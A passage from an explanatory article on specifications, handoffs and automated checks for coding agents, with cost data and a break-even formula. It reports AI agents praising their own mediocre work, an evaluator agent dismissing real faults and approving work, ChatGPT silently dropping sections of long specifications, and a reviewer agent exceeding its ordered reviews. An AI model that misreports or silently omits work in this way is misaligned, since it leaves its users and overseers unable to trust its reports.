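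Signs that this is necessary are that the agent proposes an interface the user has already rejected, keeps editing files it chose under an abandoned plan, or explains a failure with an assumption that no longer holds. The length of the session is a poor guide by comparison.

The new session receives a package with three parts. For the customer export, it could look like this:

```
Specification   version 2, replaces version 1
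Handoff         code: commit 8f3a1c
                last check: 8 of 10 met, report in check-14.txt
                files changed so far: export.py
Instruction     Version 2 is authoritative. Leave names that
                contain an email address empty, then run the
                full check.
```

The specification contains what the agent must obey, and the handoff contains what earlier sessions found. Jarmak keeps them apart because a finding may be wrong or out of date. A test may have failed because the test itself was faulty, so the new agent needs the raw output and the version of the code it came from. Open questions stay in the specification, marked as open. If two designs are still possible and a rewrite mentions only one, the other is ruled out without anyone having decided to reject it.

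The agent may draft the new specification, but Jarmak argues that an agent in a failing run shouldn't decide alone which of its interpretations to preserve. Somebody needs a comparison that shows what the draft keeps, changes and omits. For an agent's standing instruction files, Jarmak prefers small edits, because contradictions are harder to spot in a large generated rewrite. A consolidated specification is also a large rewrite, but the owner can reduce the risk by asking for a list of every old criterion and what happened to it, so that an omission shows up as a missing entry.

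Reasons for past changes belong mainly in the log, though Jarmak would keep a reason in the specification if someone might otherwise reverse the decision by accident. *StateHarness* divides an agent's working notes in a similar way. When the agent changes its hypothesis, the new hypothesis replaces the old one in the current notes, and the earlier reasoning goes into an event log with the reason for the change.

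A restart also has disadvantages. The new agent may repeat some of the exploration, and it loses knowledge that nobody wrote down.

Jarmak bases the advice on the simulated conversations by Laban and colleagues, and warns against using those results to estimate the effect on coding agents. Shen and colleagues think a clean restart might recover some of the lost performance, but they didn't test one. The higher scores in their study came from agents that started with correct code, whereas a new session usually inherits the old code with its mistakes. If the misunderstanding is already in the code, the user may also have to revert to an earlier commit. A direct test would stop agents partway through a task with changing requirements, then give half of them another correction and the other half a new session with a consolidated specification and the same code.

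### Criteria that people discover by looking at output

Nobody would have thought to write a rule about customer 5120 before seeing the data. People discover much of what they want from a piece of work only when they see an attempt.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners who used language models in commercial products. The participants used EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which the participants could edit. They also graded a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the checks that agreed best with their grades.

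The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterwards, and some participants went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs. They also found that some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen.

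The study was small, used a single prepared task, and concerned short texts by the models of its time. Its conclusion probably applies less to a CSV export, where someone can set the date format in advance, than to a report where the reader wants the right tone. But it is still a reason not to treat version 1 as final, and to store the specification's version with every grade. Someone who changes a criterion after 20 outputs can then find the earlier grades that need another look.

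*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes discovery on a larger scale. Over 12 weeks, a software engineering professor used coding agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. He wrote 88 field notes as he worked, and he and his co-authors analysed them along with the project's 18,662 commits.

The law set some of the requirements in advance, such as a minimum colour contrast. But many of the controls on the agents came from failures that became visible only during the work. When the engineer recognised that a kind of failure was recurring, he added an automatic check to detect it or changed the design so that it could no longer occur. Davis and colleagues call this governance conversion, and contrast it with methods that derive every control from obligations known before the agents start.

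This is one project by one expert, who also led the analysis, and there was no comparison project with controls fixed at the start. The case shows that such discoveries happen, but not how often or whether more planning would have prevented the failures. It also doesn't support leaving changes in the conversation, because the engineer put what he learned from the agents' mistakes into tests and tools that applied to all later work.

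### Exploring first and recording afterwards

One compromise is to explore in conversation and then record the decisions. The owner tries out a rough export with the agent, shows it to the accountant and changes things freely. When the result looks about right, the agent drafts a specification from those decisions, and the owner corrects and approves it. In a new session, an agent then does the work that the checker will evaluate.

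Logging changes as they emerge in conversation fits the evidence better than fixing the whole specification in advance or leaving changes only in the chat. FeatureLoop's agents did better when requirements arrived in stages, and Shankar and colleagues' participants couldn't write all their criteria in advance, but a rule that exists only in the chat can disappear during compaction. Yan and colleagues' ProjectGuard, which records the user's decisions, is the closest to a test of this approach, although the experiment can't isolate the benefit of recording.

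The weak point is the draft, because it can repeat the agent's mistakes. A specification drafted from the shop owner's first conversation, about exporting orders, would have contained the agent's word "active" and its promise of an Excel version. But the owner would have been more likely to notice these mistakes on two short lines in a file awaiting approval than in the middle of a chat. The owner can make such mistakes easier to notice by asking the agent to quote the message behind each criterion. The only quote supporting the Excel line would have been the remark that it "might be nice later".

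An owner who writes the criteria after seeing the finished product may be tempted to describe whatever it does. Criteria drift and lowered standards can look the same in a log, because in both cases somebody changed a criterion after seeing the output. The reason for the change often distinguishes them. "The accountant needs customer numbers to match payments" concerns the purpose of the file, while "the current tool can't do this in a minute" concerns the difficulty of the work. Difficulty may still justify an edit, but the owner should decide.

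A workable rule is to record a change from the conversation only if it could alter a checker's verdict on some possible output. By that rule, an instruction to leave customers out belongs in the specification, but a request for shorter progress messages doesn't.

The owner also has to decide what happens to the code from the exploration. It may be good enough to keep, but it contains choices that nobody discussed, so the agent that writes the checks shouldn't see it.

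## What the specification and the checks cost

Someone has to write the specification, read what the agent adds to it and keep it up to date. The agent uses tokens to read it, and the checker uses more to judge the agent's work. An outdated or mistaken specification can also do damage. Researchers have measured some of these drawbacks, but mostly one at a time and in different settings.

### Writing and reading the file

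*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, Reddit discussions and 266 code repositories. Many practitioners said they planned more up front and expected less rework in return. One team on Reddit that had compared the method with direct prompting reported that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. The team also said that after months of use it couldn't prove the code had improved.

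Agents draft most of these specifications, so writing them takes people little effort, but reading them still takes work. Several interviewees found long generated documents tiring, and most of those who used other people's tools read them only in part or had another agent review them. Some people who build such tools said they had less to read, because a short specification replaced much of the code review.

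Independent trials of the early tools were also critical. In Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), a developer rebuilt one feature of a hobby app with Spec Kit, got "a sea of markdown documents", long waits for the agent and unexpected friction, and doubted that the approach was practical. According to a summary of her article, Böckeler liked the principle of writing a specification first, but found that Kiro, Spec Kit and a third tool, Tessl, created too much to review, gave a false sense of control and coped badly with problems of different sizes. Each trial reflects one person's judgement in autumn 2025, and the tools have changed since.

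Most practitioners now avoid some of the work by skipping specifications for small tasks, one-off scripts and urgent repairs. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the repositories describe new features. But one interviewee pointed out that even a small change might affect ten other features.

Reviewers may be short of time even before anyone adds a specification. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a company that measures software teams, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, but review time rose by 91%. A good specification could shorten those reviews, but a long one gives reviewers more to read.

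The hour spent writing a specification can be useful even if no check ever fails. Some interviewees said that drafting one with an agent showed them what they hadn't yet decided. If that is the main benefit, a short plan might provide most of it.

### Tokens for specifying and checking

*Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) compares two groups of agents that write software tests. One group writes the tests directly, and the other first writes a specification of the program's behaviour and then derives the tests from it. Over five runs of the whole dataset, the agents that wrote tests directly used 243.9 million tokens and found 48 different bugs, while those that wrote a specification first used 336.7 million and found 57.

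The specification raised token use by 38% and the number of bugs found by 19%. The agents used an average of 5.1 million tokens per bug without it and 5.9 million with it, but about 10.3 million for each of the nine additional bugs. That could be worthwhile if one of the nine would have lost customer data. However, the extra tokens would have been enough for nearly two more runs of the ordinary agents, which might have found some of the nine.

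Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, recorded how many tokens a separate reviewer used when they ran their own workflow on nine projects, including books and a research paper as well as software. In this workflow, the user approves every stage, and a reviewer agent checks the documents from each stage against a fixed list of defects. The surviving records cover 111 reviews, which used at least 11.7 million tokens, or about 110,000 each. About 5% of those tokens went on the stage in which the agents did the actual work, and nearly all the rest went on reviewing specifications, plans and task lists.

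The first review flagged 15 of 20 documents for a defect serious enough to block progress. Nobody independently checked how many of the findings were real. The reviewer's instructions described a clean report as the normal result, but only five documents received one.

The agent in charge was told to order one review per document but often ordered more. In the three projects whose main transcripts survive at least in part, about half of the reviewer's recorded tokens went on 30 repeat reviews that followed a report with no blocking defect. Six of the 30 found a blocking defect, although the document had changed since the earlier report. Twenty-nine of the 30 were in one project, so half is probably not a typical share. The repeat reviews still show why the harness should count the checker's runs and enforce a limit, as it does for the agent.

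### Anthropic's game maker

Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator system is the most detailed example of what a full set of controls costs. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer there, built it because agents still went off track on complex projects and praised their own mediocre work.

All three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out technical details, because a wrong detail would carry over into everything built on it. The generator then built the product one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. After each sprint, the evaluator operated the running application through a browser, as a user would, and graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and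 the generator received a list of faults.

The specification was too general to test directly, so before each sprint the generator proposed a contract stating what it would build and how the evaluator could verify it. The two exchanged files until they agreed. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

In the main comparison, a three-agent system and a single agent received the same one-sentence request for a program to make retro-style 2D video games. The program needed a level editor, an editor for the characters' images, behaviours for the characters and a mode for playing the result. Anthropic describes the three-agent run as over 20 times more expensive than the single-agent run. The exact times and costs come from *Anthropic Agent Harness Design*, a summary of the experiment.

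| | Single agent | Planner, generator and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Written plan | None | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Playing a game | Characters ignored all input | Worked, with rough edges |

The single agent's program looked reasonable until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The code that defined the characters wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed this. The other program had better editors and a game that worked, although the character sank into a platform and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

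*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, another summary, lists two of the faults the evaluator found. A rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. A request to change the order of animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. The evaluator described both faults specifically enough for the generator to act on them.

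The evaluator wasn't this useful at first. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran had to read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions several times before the grading became reasonable. Even then, it missed small layout problems and bugs in features deep in the program. The $200 doesn't include this human work, which another team would probably have to repeat for its own kind of product.

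This is a developer's case study of a single pair of runs, so it can't show how often the larger system succeeds. The two runs also differed in several ways, so the plan, the contracts, the evaluator or the longer running time could explain the better result. Nobody gave the single agent another $9 to repair its game. Part of the $200 paid for features outside the original request, such as sound effects and links for sharing games.

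### What changed with a newer model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while Rajasekaran was trying to make the system cheaper. Rajasekaran first cut it back drastically, but the results were worse and Rajasekaran couldn't tell which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time.

The sprints were removed first, because the new model could work through a long build without them. The model also lost fewer rules to compaction than the GPT models that Salle and colleagues tested. The evaluator then checked the work only at the end of a build instead of grading every sprint. The planner was kept because without it the generator started building at once and produced a program with fewer features.

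The evaluator was now unnecessary overhead on tasks that Opus 4.6 already did reliably alone, but it was still worth its cost on tasks at the limit of the model's ability, where it found serious gaps.

Rajasekaran tested the simpler system by asking for a browser-based music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124. In its first report, the evaluator praised the design but noted that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. After the generator revised the program, the evaluator found that the recording button still recorded nothing. It couldn't judge the music, because Claude can't hear. The drop from $200 to $124 doesn't measure how much the simpler system saved, because the two runs were for different programs. Rajasekaran also reports no single-agent run for the second program.

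Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) concludes that harnesses contain assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve. Retesting them is another running cost. A team that changes models should try its usual tasks with and without each check in turn before paying for all of them again. The newer model may still need checks. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, nearly half the chains of coding requests still ended with a failing test.

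### What an instruction file adds to the bill

Researchers have studied the cost of AGENTS.md and other standing files more carefully than the cost of specifications. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. The agents worked with no file, with an agent-generated file or, in the lesser-known projects, with the developers' own file.

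| File | Projects | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Popular | -0.5 points | +20% |
| Generated | Lesser-known | -2 points | +23% |
| Developers' own | Lesser-known | +2.4 points | +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant compared with having no file, but agents solved significantly more tasks with the developers' files than with the generated ones. GPT-5.2 accounts for much of the average increase in cost. In the lesser-known projects, generated files raised its cost by half and the other three agents' costs by 11% to 16%.

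The cost rose largely because the agents followed the instructions in the files. With a file, they ran more tests, searched more and read more of the code. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Many files also contained an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent can't get from the project's other documentation.

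The study provides little evidence on whether a specification is worth writing. On the 138 newer tasks, every agent received a detailed description of the task, including the expected behaviour, so even the agents without a file had something close to a specification. The researchers also counted a task as solved if its tests passed, so a file that made an agent follow the project's conventions would not have raised its score.

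Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models, using 17 tasks and 288 runs. Claude Code solved 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with the whole file in its prompt. Codex solved 59% without the file and 57% with it. The test was too small to rule out a useful effect, because it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true difference of 30 points. Khatri also examined runs that narrowly failed and attributed the failures to design or coding mistakes that the file couldn't have prevented.

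In one of Khatri's three projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. After reading this, Claude Code ran the full set less often, 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished nearly a quarter sooner. This is an exploratory result from five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. But *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) also reports that, with a file, the average run took 130 seconds instead of 163 and produced 20% fewer tokens, mainly because a few very long runs became shorter.

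The disagreement may be partly due to what the files contain, since a warning about a slow test saves work and an instruction to run more tests adds it. Sending the text to the model uses few tokens by comparison. If the customer export's specification is 500 tokens long, including it in all 300 permitted model calls adds 150,000 tokens, not much more than one of Abdo and Brom's reviews.

### Upkeep and stale files

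A specification can become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose it requires a website to log users out after 30 minutes, and someone later deliberately changes the code to make it 60. If nobody updates the specification, the next checker will report the correct code as a fault, or an agent will change it back to 30.

The details in a specification that go out of date fastest are those about the code. In the repository sample from *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, 78% of specifications described how to build the software, and three quarters of those named specifics such as classes, functions or library versions. If a programmer renames a function, a specification that names it is out of date, even though the product does the same thing. Criteria about behaviour, like those for the customer export, don't have this problem.

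Git records show only one commit for 81.5% of the specification files in the sample. Many of these files describe a single finished change and never needed an update, and moving a file can hide its earlier history, so a single commit doesn't necessarily mean neglect. Böckeler noted that the methods she had found often left open how a team should maintain a specification over time.

Coding agents tend to follow an outdated instruction file rather than the existing code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tests this in 40 synthetic Python projects whose instruction files describe old conventions. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the existing code in 4.2% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its replies but still followed the file, and Codex sometimes rewrote working code to match the file.

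Adding one sentence that gave existing code precedence over the file raised the share to 91.4%. That is a very easy fix for a file of conventions, but it would defeat the purpose of a specification, because an existing export that lists email addresses would overrule the criterion that forbids them. A team therefore needs to keep conventions and acceptance criteria in separate files, with a different precedence rule for each.

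Retiring a specification when its task is finished takes the least upkeep. The team keeps the old versions for later comparisons but moves them out of the folders that agents search. A team that wants a permanent description of the product has to update it whenever the product's behaviour changes.

### Mistakes that spread from the file

If an agent writes a misunderstanding into the specification, the same mistake can carry over into the code and the tests, so that all three agree. A person who reads the specification can catch the mistake at the start, so it is risky to save time by leaving that reading to another agent.

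*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) describes a simulated online bank. Farchi wrote the specification in ordinary language with some mathematics, had ChatGPT generate the code and deliberately didn't read it line by line. ChatGPT also translated the specification into formal contracts for each operation. The contract for a transfer named a user and an account but didn't require the account to belong to that user, so it allowed one customer to spend another's money.

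Farchi had a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money in the bank. The proof was correct but didn't reveal the fault, because stealing from one account to fill another leaves the total unchanged. Farchi found the missing condition by reviewing the contract and restored it from the original specification.

The AI also sometimes dropped tasks or whole sections without saying so once a specification grew past a few pages. Farchi doesn't report how often. The paper describes one author's work and has no comparison group. It also used the ChatGPT of early 2026, so newer models may do better. Still, the owner of a long specification can't assume that an agent has dealt with all of it.

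Removing detail from the specification lowered the quality of the code in Chacón Sartori's experiment, so keeping every specification short isn't a complete answer. A team can instead divide a long specification into tasks and give each agent only the part it needs. Numbering the criteria also helps. If version 1 of the customer export has ten criteria and the checker returns nine verdicts, a one-line script can reject the report.

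### When the practice pays for itself

A simple estimate can help decide whether a task needs a specification and checks. They pay for themselves when

```
p * r * L  >  W + n * C

p   chance that the agent departs from the objective
    in a way that causes costly rework
r   share of such departures that the checks catch in time
L   hours of rework that catching one saves
W   hours to write and review the specification
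n   number of checks
C   hours that a person spends on each check
```

The left side is the rework time the owner can expect to avoid, and the right side is the time spent writing the specification and checking against it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the checks catch 60% of the departures that would need rework, and each would take eight hours to fix. The specification takes an hour to write, and the owner spends six minutes on each of five checks. The right side is then 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 hours.

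| Chance of a costly departure | Expected saving | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 × 0.6 × 8 = 1.92 hours | 1.5 hours | Gains 0.42 hours |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.6 × 8 = 0.96 hours | 1.5 hours | Loses 0.54 hours |

With these numbers, checking breaks even when the chance of a departure is about 31%. If a better model lowers that chance from 40% to 20%, a useful check is no longer worth the time, much as Rajasekaran found with Opus 4.6. The size of the task matters just as much. If a departure would take only two hours to repair, checking saves less than half an hour even at a 40% chance. Such a task may justify only a single check against three criteria that take ten minutes to write.

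A team can convert the token bill into hours and add it to the time spent on the specification and checks, including any upkeep. If one specification serves several similar tasks, the time spent writing it can be divided among them. The person who writes the specification may not be the one who benefits, since it saves rework for whoever maintains the software later.

False alarms also take time. If a share f of the checks wrongly reject good work and each false alarm takes F hours to sort out, they add n × f × F hours. Suppose one check in five is wrong, a rate within the range that Zhong and colleagues found for agent-written checks, and the owner needs half an hour to discover each error. The total then rises from 1.5 to 2 hours, and the practice no longer saves time even at a 40% chance of a time-consuming departure.

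Rework can't undo a harm such as sending customers' email addresses to the accountant. The owner can include it by estimating its chance h, the share s that the checks would stop in time and its size H, expressed in hours:

```
p * r * L  +  h * s * H   >   W + n * (C + f * F)
```

The extra term is 1.2 hours if the chance is 2%, the checks would stop 60% of cases, and the owner considers the harm as bad as 100 hours of lost work. The left side then comes to 2.16 hours, more than the 2 hours on the right, even when the chance of a costly departure is only 20%. The result depends heavily on H, and for some harms no number of hours is a sensible equivalent. If the check runs only after the file has gone to the accountant, s is zero.
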